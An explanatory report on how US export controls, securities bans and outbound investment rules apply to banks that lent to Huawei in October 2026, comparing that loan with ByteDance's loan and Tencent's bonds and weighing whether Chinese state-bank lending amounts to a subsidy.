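No US rule bans all lending to Huawei, and even an American bank could legally give Huawei an ordinary loan. But a loan to make or buy Ascend chips would probably break US export rules, which apply to banks of every nationality, including the six that lent to Huawei in October 2026. Those banks' legal position therefore depends heavily on whether their loan was for chips or for "general corporate purposes", though the distinction makes little difference to Huawei's accounts.

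### Why the Entity List doesn't ban loans

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the movement of goods, software and technology. The Treasury keeps a separate list of "specially designated nationals". Americans must freeze the assets of anyone on that list and may not do business with them. Huawei is on the Entity List but not on the Treasury's, so its money isn't frozen.

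*Part 736* of the export regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contains ten general prohibitions. Prohibition Five, which enforces the Entity List, covers exporting, re-exporting and transferring items but doesn't mention money. Prohibition Seven, on American support for weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, does name financing, as does Prohibition Ten. The omission from Prohibition Five therefore appears deliberate.

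BIS confirmed this reading in guidance to banks on 9 October 2024. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) states that being on a BIS list "does not by itself prevent a party from receiving services". But BIS told banks to weigh a listing heavily when judging a customer's risk, and to ask listed customers that trade in controlled goods to certify that they have proper compliance checks.

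Five sets of rules and guidance could still affect a lender to Huawei.

| Rule or guidance | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Prohibition Ten | In the export rules since the 1990s | Financing an item known to be involved in a violation | In force in the text of April 2026 |
| Guidance to financial institutions | October 2024 | How banks should avoid breaking Prohibition Ten | Advice, not a new regulation |
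| Guidance on Ascend chips | May 2025 | Presumes that certain Huawei chips involve a violation | No change recorded by May 2026 |
| Securities ban | August 2021 | Americans' trading in listed Chinese companies' securities | No end date |
| Outbound investment rules | January 2025 | American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum computing | Wider rules due by March 2027 |

There is no sign that Washington had repealed any of them by December 2026.

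### Financing an Ascend chip

General Prohibition Ten bars a lender from financing an item that falls under US export rules if the lender knows that somebody has violated those rules, or is about to, in connection with the item. The prohibition applies regardless of the bank's nationality or the loan's currency. Lending in offshore yuan keeps Huawei's payments away from American banks, but it doesn't exempt the loan. A related provision in BIS's enforcement rules also covers negotiations, so a banker could commit a violation before lending any money.

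Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a bank deliberately ignores facts or avoids learning them.

The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips makes it hard for a bank to plead ignorance. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave three points at which a Chinese AI chip had probably needed a US licence:

- when the designer sent its files to the factory, even if both were in China
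- when the factory sent the finished chips back
- when a company with certain Entity List designations took part in the deal.

BIS concluded that there was a "high probability" of a violation unless someone had obtained permission. The definition of knowledge uses nearly the same phrase. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guidance as restricting finance by both Americans and foreigners. Possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of the right to receive American exports.

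The Ascend 950, which Huawei started mass-producing after the guidance was issued, isn't on the guidance's list of chips. Its absence probably doesn't help a lender, because BIS described the list as incomplete and applied the same reasoning to every Chinese-designed chip above its speed threshold. BIS measures speed by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. The 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 8,000, above the main threshold of 4,800 set in October 2023.

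Prohibition Ten applies to the chip no matter who holds it, so it also affects banks that lend to Huawei's customers. A bank that lent DeepSeek money to buy 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would have the same problem as one that lent Huawei money to make them.

### When the loan is for general purposes

If a bank lends Huawei 2.5 billion yuan under a contract that says the money will pay SMIC for Ascend wafers, the bank is financing identifiable items that BIS presumes to involve a violation. If the money instead goes into the general account from which Huawei pays wages, phone suppliers and SMIC, it is much harder to show that the bank financed a particular chip.

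Neither set of guidance explains how closely a loan must be connected to an item. A bank that lends for general purposes is probably safe if it has good reason to think the money will go to something else, such as offices. It is less safe if Huawei has shown it a budget in which most of the new spending is on Ascend. Refusing to look at the budget wouldn't help, since deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge.

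Only one of the two Chinese accounts of the October loan, in 信報財經新聞, gives chips as a purpose. The six banks have a much weaker defence if the contract names chips. Otherwise, they can point to the rest of Huawei's large business, although they surely knew the company was spending heavily on Ascend.

BIS asks banks to review transactions afterwards for warning signs, since they rarely have enough information to check each one in advance. It recommends checking cross-border payments in real time against some groups on the Entity List, but this recommendation doesn't cover the footnote 1 group, which includes Huawei. A match with a restricted-party list is still a warning sign in a later review. If the bank can't resolve it, BIS advises against further business with the parties involved.

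BIS may also tell a bank about a violation after the bank has reported something suspicious. BIS then expects the bank to stop financing the goods, if necessary by dropping the customer. In *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions*, the law firm Davis Polk describes this as a significant expansion of banks' duties, even though BIS adopted no new regulation.

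### Bonds, and loans that resemble shares

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) bars Americans from trading the securities of certain Chinese companies connected with defence or surveillance. OFAC (2021) included Huawei in the list it published that June. The ban covers bonds as well as shares, in any currency and on any market. It applies to a subsidiary only if OFAC has listed it by name, so a buyer has to check which Huawei company issued a bond.

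The ban doesn't cover a bank loan that its original lenders keep, because such a loan isn't a publicly traded security. According to OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, Americans may still buy goods and services from the listed companies or sell to them, and US banks don't have to block the companies' transactions. Americans who already own the securities may keep them.

The outbound investment rules cover loans only if they give the lender rights like a shareholder's, such as a share of profits or a seat on the board, as the law firm Robinson Cole explains. An ordinary loan with interest and a repayment date doesn't qualify, however large it is. If a loan does give the lender such rights and the borrower is on the Entity List, a deal that an American would otherwise only have to report is forbidden, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently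 Asked Questions* (2024).

The maximum civil penalty is about $368,000 (which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. An American bank that provided a sixth of Huawei's loan in return for a share of profits could therefore be fined up to about $750 million.

An ordinary loan can also become an investment if the borrower defaults and the lenders take voting shares in it. The rules generally exempt a member of a lending group that can't act alone against the borrower and isn't the group's agent. McGuireWoods, another law firm, warns that the rules may cover the agent when it seizes collateral for the others. This is unlikely to matter for Huawei unless its lenders negotiated unusual collateral, because its trade union committee owns almost all of its shares.

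Congress has since voted to widen the investment rules. President Trump signed the change on 18 December 2025, giving the Treasury 450 days to write regulations, according to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*. That period ends around 13 March 2027, early in the term of Huawei's seven-year loan.

### Four possible lenders

The table applies these rules to four kinds of bank. A "chip loan" is a loan that the bank knows will pay for Ascend chips made without the necessary US licences.

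| Lender | Forbidden | Risky | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank | Chip loans, loans with shareholder-like rights, trading Huawei's covered securities | General-purpose loans | Ordinary loans for clearly unrelated uses |
| European bank with a New York branch | Chip loans anywhere; the other two for the branch | General-purpose loans, especially if staff in New York help arrange them | Ordinary loans for unrelated uses; trading Huawei's bonds outside the US |
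| Chinese state bank with a New York branch | The same as for the European bank | The same as for the European bank | The same as for the European bank |
| Chinese bank without a New York branch | Chip loans | General-purpose loans, though the US has less power to punish the bank | Ordinary loans for unrelated uses; trading Huawei's bonds |

An American bank has the least freedom because the investment rules also treat its foreign branches as American. The rules don't treat a foreign subsidiary as American, but they require its US parent to take all reasonable steps to stop it from making forbidden investments.

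A European bank that opens a branch in New York is still European, so its Paris or Frankfurt office can do things that the branch can't. But Americans with a say in the bank's decisions may not direct it to make an investment that would be illegal for them. American investigators can also question the branch's staff, and US courts can reach its assets. Huawei can already borrow very cheaply in China, so a European bank would have little to gain from taking that risk.

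The same rules apply to a Chinese state bank with a New York branch. At least three of the October lenders have one (ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank). They still lent to Huawei when foreign banks did not, probably because they had different reasons to lend. In 2019, ICBC's head office overruled its London compliance staff to keep Huawei's business.

Prohibition Ten still applies to a Chinese bank without a US branch, but such a bank has less to lose. American officials would have trouble obtaining its records or collecting a fine. They could threaten its access to dollars, but that would matter less to a bank that mostly lends yuan at home. If Washington put more pressure on the big state banks, Beijing could move Huawei's riskiest loans to a bank without a US branch, though it might not be able to lend as much or as cheaply.

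### What bankers in Asia were worried about

At least nine bankers at global lenders privately worried that loans involving advanced chips and China would draw attention from US officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Asia Bankers Fear US Scrutiny of Loans Involving Chips, China* (8 January 2026). Their banks had financed or been offered deals that would let Chinese customers use American chips remotely, and some of the deals led to arguments inside the banks about whether the profit was worth the risk. The story was about access to American chips, not Huawei's own, so it isn't evidence that these banks had considered and rejected a loan to Huawei.

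Later in the year, Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to a possible loan for Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The clause makes the borrower responsible for obeying US export controls and the Entity List, and a breach could let the banks declare a default. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reports that the loan could reach $6.6 billion. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their terms hadn't changed, and that American banks had more to fear.

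Lenders, including non-American ones, became more careful after the new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. Citigroup, the Dutch bank ING, France's Natixis and Singapore's United Overseas Bank asked the Indonesian company Zankore whether it could legally receive and rent out the Nvidia chips it planned to buy. Zankore had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but hadn't drawn any of it, and the effort to bring in more lenders had stalled, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). A lawyer in Singapore expected some lenders to demand a US licence before releasing money for chips.

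That solution wouldn't work well for Ascend. Nvidia's customers can apply for a licence and show it to their bank. But BIS presumes it will refuse applications to supply Huawei, and it generally doesn't authorise deals that Prohibition Ten forbids. A cautious bank could therefore wait for Zankore's paperwork, but it would probably have to turn down a loan for Ascend chips.

The new rules haven't stopped banks from lending for AI. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025. Foreign banks also joined ByteDance's loan in September, so their absence from Huawei's loan doesn't mean they are avoiding Chinese technology companies in general.

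### Should the US use finance to slow Huawei's chipmaking?

Supporters of financial restrictions argue that American money shouldn't help companies that strengthen China's military. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made this argument when he welcomed the wider investment rules in December 2025, Kharon reported. Marco Rubio, then a senator, complained to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen that OFAC had weakened the securities ban by letting Americans keep their holdings and collect dividends. He thought this encouraged investors to wait for the ban to end.

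Both men were writing about investment, but their argument applies at least as well to loans. Huawei is unlisted, so it relies more on lenders than a listed company does. Banks also see payments that export officials don't. Hdeel Abdelhady, a lawyer who advises on these rules, calls banks "regulatory gatekeepers" for that reason in *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024).

The Treasury has defended narrower rules over broad limits on investment, saying it wants to protect national security while keeping investment open, making the rules easy to follow and limiting unintended effects. The Biden administration wrote that explanation in December 2024, and the Trump administration kept it when it updated the document in May 2025. The Treasury hasn't applied this argument specifically to Huawei's loans.

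A stronger, practical objection is that Huawei can borrow from Chinese banks instead, as it did in 2019. Even if the absence of foreign banks in 2026 raised Huawei's interest rate by half a percentage point, it would pay an extra 75 million yuan a year on the 15 billion yuan loan, less than 0.1% of its 2025 research spending. The memory shortage also limits Huawei's output of its best Ascend chips more than money does.

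A ban on American loans would therefore do little to slow Huawei. Threatening the New York branches of China's state banks could do much more, because those banks need dollars for their other customers. But it could also disrupt trade unrelated to chips and invite retaliation from Beijing. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment affect Huawei's production more directly. The case for financial pressure may improve later in the loan's term, if Chinese memory output grows and money becomes a tighter limit on how many chips Huawei can make.

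信報財經新聞 reported no US response to the October loan, but its article appeared the day the news broke, which left little time for one. The main new US chip measure in the following weeks, the November rule, covered Chinese companies' access to American chips, not Huawei's borrowing.

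## ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan of September 2026

Six weeks before Bloomberg reported Huawei's loan, ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion from 28 banks, 13 of them foreign. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is unlisted like Huawei and is spending heavily on AI. Its loan is about 13 times the size of Huawei's. ICBC alone lent $3 billion of it, more than Huawei borrowed from all six of its banks.

Most details of the loan come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as they do for Huawei's. But Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) cites the magazine's own source close to ByteDance for the amount, the three-year term and the American banks that coordinated the deal, Citigroup and JPMorgan.

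### How the loan grew

In June 2026 ByteDance was in early talks to borrow about $20 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026). It wanted a new loan rather than a refinancing, for three years with an option to extend to five. Banks then offered more than $30 billion, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*, and ByteDance seems to have accepted nearly all of it. The only larger loan in Asia in 2026 was the $40 billion that the Japanese investor SoftBank borrowed to fund its stake in OpenAI.

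ByteDance signed the loan in the week before 14 September, according to 香港商報's *字節跳動傳獲28家銀行逾2300億貸款* (2026). The table uses that newspaper's figures, and the two "other" rows are calculated from them by subtraction.

| Lenders | Number of banks | Total | Average per bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBC | 1 | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Bank of China | 1 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| China Construction Bank | 1 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
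| Other Chinese banks | 12 | $11.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| HSBC and two other foreign banks | 3 | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Other foreign banks | 10 | $6.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

The 15 Chinese banks provided $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total, which was almost enough to meet ByteDance's original target without foreign lenders. The foreign banks let it borrow much more, and competition from them probably lowered the price. Citigroup and JPMorgan seem the most likely to be the two unnamed banks that matched HSBC's $1.5 billion, but neither bank's share is public.

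The three banks named in Huawei's loan lent ByteDance a total of $7 billion. If Huawei's six lenders contributed equally, the same three lent Huawei about $1.1 billion. ByteDance made about $50 billion in profit in 2025, compared with roughly $10 billion for Huawei. But ByteDance's loan was larger even relative to profit, at 59% of a year's profit compared with 22% for Huawei's.

### A lower price than in 2024

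ByteDance pays an opening margin of 68 basis points over the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), compared with 85 on its previous offshore loan, in 2024. The difference saves about $50 million a year on $29.6 billion. The word "opening" suggests that the margin could change later, perhaps if ByteDance extends the loan. The fees are not public, so the full cost may have fallen by more or less than the margin did.

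| | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.335 billion | $10.8 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Margin | 280 basis points over Libor | 85 over SOFR | 68 over SOFR |
| Lenders | At least 12 | About 20 | 28 |
| Leading banks | Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Bank of China, CMB Wing Lung | Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan | Citigroup, JPMorgan |

Libor was the main dollar benchmark before SOFR. The 2019 margin comes from The Star's *TikTok owner gets a US$1.3bil loan from Wall Street* (2019). At 280 basis points, ByteDance would pay $829 million a year in interest above the benchmark on the 2026 loan, instead of $201 million.

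Li, Tham and colleagues reported in *ByteDance taps banks for $9.5 bln Asia dollar corporate loan, sources say* that ByteDance planned to use part of the 2024 loan to refinance an older $5 billion loan. If it refinanced the full $5 billion, $5.8 billion of the 2024 loan was new money. Even the $20 billion ByteDance first sought in 2026 was more than three times that amount.

### What ByteDance wants the money for

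The stated purpose is again general corporate purposes, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). Caixin's source said more specifically that the money was for AI.

ByteDance probably means to spend much of the loan outside China, though the evidence for this is indirect. The loan is in dollars, and the South China Morning Post reported that the company's 2024 dollar loan would probably help its overseas operations. ByteDance also has large expenses in dollars, including more than $1 billion a year for using OpenAI's models through Microsoft. However, The Next Web connects the new loan with a group of data centres in Inner Mongolia. The November rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad may also force ByteDance to change its plans.

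Reports of ByteDance's capital spending (spending on lasting assets such as data centres) for 2026 differ by a factor of about three. In May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) described talks inside the company about spending up to $70 billion, more than double the 2025 figure. An earlier report put the plan at 160 billion yuan, or about $24 billion. The Next Web notes that $70 billion may have been only one option under discussion.

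The size of the loan fits the $70 billion spending figure better than the $24 billion one. ByteDance intended to pay for much of the $70 billion from its 2025 profit of about $50 billion. That would leave a gap of about $20 billion, the amount it asked banks for a month later. If it planned to spend only $24 billion, its profit would be about twice what it needed, and it would have much less reason to borrow. But the match could be a coincidence, and ByteDance could also be borrowing for several years of spending at once.

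Some of the loan could reach Huawei, since ByteDance also buys from Chinese chip suppliers, which The Next Web doesn't name. If ByteDance spent 1% of the loan on Ascend 950DTs at $16,000 each, it would get 18,500 of them, supply permitting. American banks, which can't knowingly finance these chips, would then have helped pay for them.

### Tencent's bonds

Tencent instead raised about $5.7 billion from bond investors in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent raises $7.2b in debt sale as demand defies AI scrutiny* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. The sale closed on 21 October, the day before Bloomberg reported Huawei's loan. Tencent, too, said the money was for general corporate purposes. Its capital spending had more than doubled, to 96.3 billion yuan in the first half of the year.

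The October terms below come from 腾讯控股's announcement of the completed sale, *根据全球中期票据计划完成发行18亿美元及人民币260亿元票据* (2026). The June rates come from 腾讯控股's *根据全球中期票据计划对24.5亿美元及人民币150亿元票据进行定价* (2026), which covers an earlier sale of bonds with the same maturities.

| Currency | Amount in October | Tenor | Yearly interest, October | Yearly interest, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | $1.3 billion | 10 years | 6.10% | 5.00% |
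| US dollars | $0.5 billion | 20 years | 6.75% | 5.60% |
| Offshore yuan | 20 billion yuan | 10 years | 2.40% | 2.50% |
| Offshore yuan | 6 billion yuan | 30 years | 3.00% | 3.10% |

In four months, the interest rate Tencent paid to borrow in dollars rose by more than a percentage point, while its yuan rate fell slightly. Tencent responded by borrowing more in yuan, which made up about 68% of its October bond sale, up from 47% in June. Huawei took out its yuan loan under the same market conditions. The 2.40% rate on Tencent's ten-year yuan bonds is a rough guide to what Huawei might pay, since it's a recent public rate for long-term offshore yuan borrowing. At that rate, interest on 15 billion yuan would be 360 million yuan a year. But Tencent has strong credit ratings, faces no comparable US sanctions, and borrowed at a fixed rate.

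Bonds gave Tencent access to investors who don't normally join bank loans. Asset managers bought 89% of the 20-year dollar bonds, according to 久期财经's *腾讯控股发行合计18亿美元债券，息票率6.1%和6.75%* (2026). North American investors bought 37% of the 20-year bonds and 13% of the ten-year ones, about $350 million in total. Fees and discounts took only 0.4% of the 26 billion yuan raised from the yuan bonds, leaving net proceeds of 25.89 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯控股：根据全球中期票据计划对18亿美元及人民币260亿元票据进行定价* (2026).

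Huawei could use only part of this route. The US securities ban would keep Americans from buying its bonds, but Chinese banks could still sell them to other investors offshore.

### Why American banks lend to ByteDance but not Huawei

| | ByteDance | Tencent | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Syndicated loan | Bonds | Loan from six banks |
| Amount | $29.6 billion | $1.8 billion and 26 billion yuan | 15 billion yuan |
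| Tenor | 3 years, extendable to 5 | 10 to 30 years | 7 years |
| American banks | Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated | JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley helped coordinate | None reported |
| ICBC, Bank of China, China Construction Bank | Lent $7 billion | Helped coordinate the yuan sale | Lent unknown amounts |

Huawei's legal position best explains why no American banks joined its loan. Huawei is on the Entity List, there is a criminal case against it, and there are rules on financing its Ascend chips. ByteDance is not on the Entity List, and the US government has approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to it.

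The two companies' loans in 2019 support this. In April, ByteDance took its first syndicated loan from a group that The Star (2019) described as dominated by Wall Street banks. In July, after the Entity List decision, Huawei's offshore loan came only from Chinese banks. Huawei paid 130 to 160 basis points over its benchmark including fees, much less than the 280 ByteDance paid before fees. Foreign banks chose ByteDance even though this gap, despite the loans' different currencies, is wide enough to suggest that Huawei was the safer borrower, unless its Chinese lenders were charging too little.

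Political hostility in Washington evidently didn't stop American banks from doing business with ByteDance. They coordinated its 2024 loan a few months after Congress passed a law to ban TikTok in the US unless ByteDance sold it. The law threatened part of ByteDance's business, which banks could allow for in the loan's price, but it didn't make lending to the company a legal risk in itself.

Foreign revenue is a weaker explanation. Income from TikTok abroad should help ByteDance repay a dollar loan, but Huawei also earns about 30% of its revenue outside China, which came to roughly $40 billion in 2025. Huawei's business abroad was enough to attract 25 foreign banks in 2017. ByteDance publishes no accounts, so its foreign revenue can't be compared directly with Huawei's.

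The choice of currency also doesn't determine which banks can lend. Chinese banks provided most of ByteDance's dollars, while JPMorgan and HSBC helped coordinate Tencent's yuan bonds. But American banks are less useful to Huawei because it needs yuan, which Chinese banks have plenty of and can lend cheaply.

Existing relationships with banks probably helped ByteDance. Citigroup, JPMorgan and HSBC joined its 2019 loan and were involved again in 2026. Zhong and Tse (2019) reported that Wall Street banks were lending to Chinese start-ups in the hope of winning later business. For ByteDance, which was still unlisted in 2026, that business could include a very large share sale. A bank that already knows ByteDance's private accounts can also approve a new loan more easily. But Huawei also had long relationships with banks, including HSBC, and no foreign bank joined its July 2019 loan.

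## Whether a state-bank loan is a subsidy

A loan from a state bank contains a subsidy only if the bank charges less than a commercial lender would charge the same borrower. The interest rate on Huawei's October loan is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a subsidy. But any subsidy was probably small. Even if the six banks undercharged Huawei by two percentage points for seven years, the discount would be worth less than Huawei spends on research in four days.

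### Commercial rate minus actual rate

Economists measure the subsidy by the interest the borrower saves. For each year, they multiply the outstanding debt by the gap between the commercial rate and the actual rate. They then discount each saving, because a yuan saved in 2033 is worth less than a yuan today, and add up the results:

Subsidy = sum over each year *t* of: debt in year *t* × (commercial rate − actual rate) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

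At an assumed discount rate of 3%, a saving of 150 million yuan is worth 146 million today if it comes in the first year and 122 million if it comes in the seventh. The last column below compares the total with Huawei's research spending in 2025.

| Rate gap | Saving in the first year | Value today if repaid at the end | Value today with equal yearly repayments | Research spending equal to the third column |
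|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 75 million yuan | 467 million yuan | 275 million yuan | 0.9 days |
| 1 point | 150 million yuan | 935 million yuan | 550 million yuan | 1.8 days |
| 2 points | 300 million yuan | 1,869 million yuan | 1,100 million yuan | 3.5 days |

A two-point gap is hard to believe at current interest rates unless a commercial lender would charge Huawei much more than Tencent, perhaps because of US sanctions. Tencent pays 2.40% on its ten-year offshore yuan bonds. If a commercial lender would charge Huawei the same, a two-point discount would bring Huawei's rate down to 0.40%, which is less than the Chinese government pays. The government sold 5 billion yuan of bonds in Hong Kong in August with a yearly coupon of 1.38%, according to HKMA's *Tender Result* (2026), a notice from the city's monetary authority.

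Cheap credit would save Huawei more if it covered all 257 billion yuan of its bank loans. An interest rate one percentage point lower would then save the company 2.57 billion yuan a year, or about 1.3% of its research spending.

### The OECD's estimates

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has applied this test to hundreds of manufacturers. The newest edition of its study, *OECD MAGIC Database of Industrial Subsidies* (1 June 2026), covers 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups, 147 of them Chinese, in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. Huawei is probably included, since the industries include telecommunications equipment and the sample isn't limited to listed companies. But the figures for individual companies are confidential, according to the OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025).

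The researchers rarely know the rate on a particular loan, so they estimate an average for each company. Suppose a company pays 6 billion yuan in interest in a year when its debt averages 200 billion. Its average rate is 3%. The OECD compares this with a benchmark that has three parts:

- a base rate for nearly risk-free lending in the same currency, say 3%
- an extra charge for the risk that the company won't repay, based on its credit rating, say 0.8%
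- a further charge for any government support that makes the company look safer than it is, say 0.4%.

The benchmark in this invented case is 4.2%, so the gap is 1.2 points and the year's subsidy is 2.4 billion yuan.

Huawei's half-year accounts don't contain enough information to repeat this calculation. Dividing its financing costs of 5.3 billion yuan by its average debt gives about 4% a year, far more than it pays on its recent bonds. The cost figure probably includes exchange-rate losses or other items besides interest.

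Chinese companies received subsidies worth about 2.4% of their revenue over the whole period, including 1.6 percentage points from cheap loans. North American companies received 0.9%, according to the South China Morning Post. In 2024, cheap loans to Chinese companies were worth 1.7% of revenue, about half of their total subsidies, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The OECD says loans play a large role in Chinese subsidies because state and policy banks in China make most company loans at rates close to the official one-year benchmark.

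Subsidies to Chinese chip companies reached nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a long-run world average of just over 2%. However, the OECD finds that cheap loans are not very large in technology industries, because companies there rely more on shareholders' money than on debt, and tax breaks are a bigger part of the support. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* reports that chip subsidies have also risen in most other regions since 2020, though they remain larger relative to revenue in China.

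The new edition does not yet count below-market state investment in companies' shares, which may be the most important kind of support for chipmakers. An older OECD study, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, did count it, and found more than $50 billion of government support for 21 large semiconductor companies between 2014 and 2018. According to TechNode (2019), Chinese companies received 86% of the below-market investment in shares, and support for SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, exceeded 40% of its revenue.

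### Is the benchmark too high?

In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo (2026) make the most serious criticism, which is that the OECD's base rate treats China's loan prime rate as the lowest rate a good borrower could expect. In practice it is closer to the middle of the rates banks charge. In March 2026 banks charged less than the loan prime rate on 48.8% of loans and more on 41.9%. Mortgage rates have also been below the five-year loan prime rate since 2023, which Zhu and Guo attribute to weak demand for housing rather than a subsidy to homeowners.

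This criticism is persuasive. The one-year loan prime rate was 3.0% in mid-2025. If it was still near that level in October 2026, Tencent's 2.40% bonds would count as subsidised under a benchmark based on it, even though Tencent sold them on an open market. Huawei's loan could easily count as subsidised too, even if its banks gave it no special treatment.

Zhu and Guo also argue that China's newer industries don't depend on bank credit. They studied more than 5,300 listed companies from 2018 to 2025. Construction, utilities and transport took on about half of the new debt, while electronics and four other advanced industries took on 22%. Government grants to SMIC fell from nearly 5% of its revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025. The OECD's figure of over 40% is much higher mainly because it also includes investment in shares. Zhu and Guo treat money from shareholders as market finance, which is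 doubtful when the shareholder is a state fund.

Their evidence fits Huawei less well than it fits the companies they studied. They reason that if banks were subsidising advanced companies with cheap long-term loans, those companies would have mostly long-term debt, but about half of their debt is short-term. In June 2026, only about a quarter of Huawei's debt was due within a year, a smaller share than even in the construction and power group. This shows that Huawei's banks are unusually willing to lend to it long-term, though not that those loans are cheap. Guo used to work at China's central bank, which may affect how he sees the banking system.

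China's commerce ministry rejected the OECD study too. It complained that the study's definition of a subsidy departs from the World Trade Organization consensus and that the study credits Chinese companies' success "solely to government subsidies", the South China Morning Post reported. The second complaint is inaccurate, because the OECD attributes almost 60% of Chinese companies' gains in world market share to subsidies, leaving more than 40% to other factors.

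The OECD describes its figures as conservative, partly because they leave out cheap land, cheap energy and investment in shares. The total for Chinese chipmakers may therefore be too low even if the loan estimates are too high.

### How state money reaches technology companies

China's central bank supports technology lending through a relending facility. After a commercial bank makes a qualifying loan, the central bank lends that bank money for a year at a low rate, which was 1.25% in March 2026 according to MNI's *PBOC To Enhance Tech, Green Fund Raising* (2026). The central bank started the facility in April 2024 with 500 billion yuan and has expanded it several times since. On 29 September 2026, about three weeks before Bloomberg reported Huawei's loan, it raised the limit from 1.2 trillion to 1.4 trillion yuan. It also began to refinance all of each qualifying loan instead of 60%, according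 to Yicai Global's *China’s Central Bank Unveils New Monetary Easing Package to Spur Lending* (2026).

The benefit to a bank is modest. Suppose it lends a company 100 million yuan and normally pays 1.6% for its funds, an invented figure. Before September it could replace 60 million yuan of those funds with central bank money and save 210,000 yuan a year. Now it can replace all 100 million and save 350,000. If the bank passes on the whole saving, the company's rate falls by 0.35 percentage points.

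Huawei's loan doesn't look like a natural candidate for the facility, which the People's Bank of China (PBOC) designed for small technology companies taking out their first loans and for companies replacing equipment. Huawei is too big for the first group. It could conceivably qualify for the second by buying equipment in mainland China, but an offshore loan for general corporate purposes is a poor fit.

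Interest subsidies are worth more to the borrower. Since July 2024 the finance ministry has paid 1.5 percentage points of the interest on loans for equipment upgrades, according to Caixin's *China expands loan support for tech innovations and equipment upgrades*. A company that borrows 100 million yuan at 2.5% pays the bank 2.5 million a year and gets 1.5 million back. In January 2026 the ministry extended the scheme to more technology lending. The programme now covers 14 sectors, including AI and electronics, according to Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan*.

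If Huawei's loan qualified, the government would pay 225 million yuan a year, but there is no evidence that it does. Looking only at a loan's interest rate can miss this kind of subsidy, because a bank can charge the full commercial rate while the government pays more than half of the interest.

Policy banks have their own source of cheap funding, called pledged supplementary lending, in which they borrow from the central bank against collateral such as high-grade bonds. In its September package, the central bank cut the one-year rate on these loans from 1.75% to 1.5% and allowed the banks to use them for networks of computing centres, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank announces enhanced financial support for economy* (2026). Huawei could benefit if companies that build such centres buy Ascend chips, although none of its three known lenders is a policy bank.

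China Development Bank had lent 366 companies 213.3 billion yuan for technology and equipment upgrades by the end of May 2026. Xinhua's *China Development Bank loans 213.3 bln yuan for tech transformation, equipment upgrades* (2026) reports that such lending rose 120% in the first five months of the year, and that the bank gave the relending facility as one reason. Nearly 70% of the money went to modernising traditional industries. The average was about 583 million yuan per company, so Huawei's October loan was about 26 times that average. The bank hasn't said whether Huawei was among the 366.

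The state also buys shares in chip companies through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which it set up in 2014 to invest $23 billion. The fund raised a third round of 344 billion yuan in May 2024, partly from ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank. A company that receives such an investment pays no interest and has no deadline for returning the money. The investment includes a subsidy if the fund accepts a lower return than a private investor would. For example, if a private investor would want 12% a year on 10 billion yuan and the fund accepts 4%, the subsidy is 800 million yuan a year.

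This kind of subsidy can help Huawei without appearing in its accounts. If the fund's money lets SMIC build more production lines or charge less for wafers, Huawei can make more Ascend chips or make them more cheaply. By March 2026, officials, banks and local governments had set up other technology funds worth more than 350 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

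### Government money for Huawei

Huawei received 7.3 billion yuan in government grants in 2023, according to a China Money Network summary of a Fox News article. That is nearly 50 times what Huawei would save in a year if the banks undercharged it by one percentage point on the October loan.

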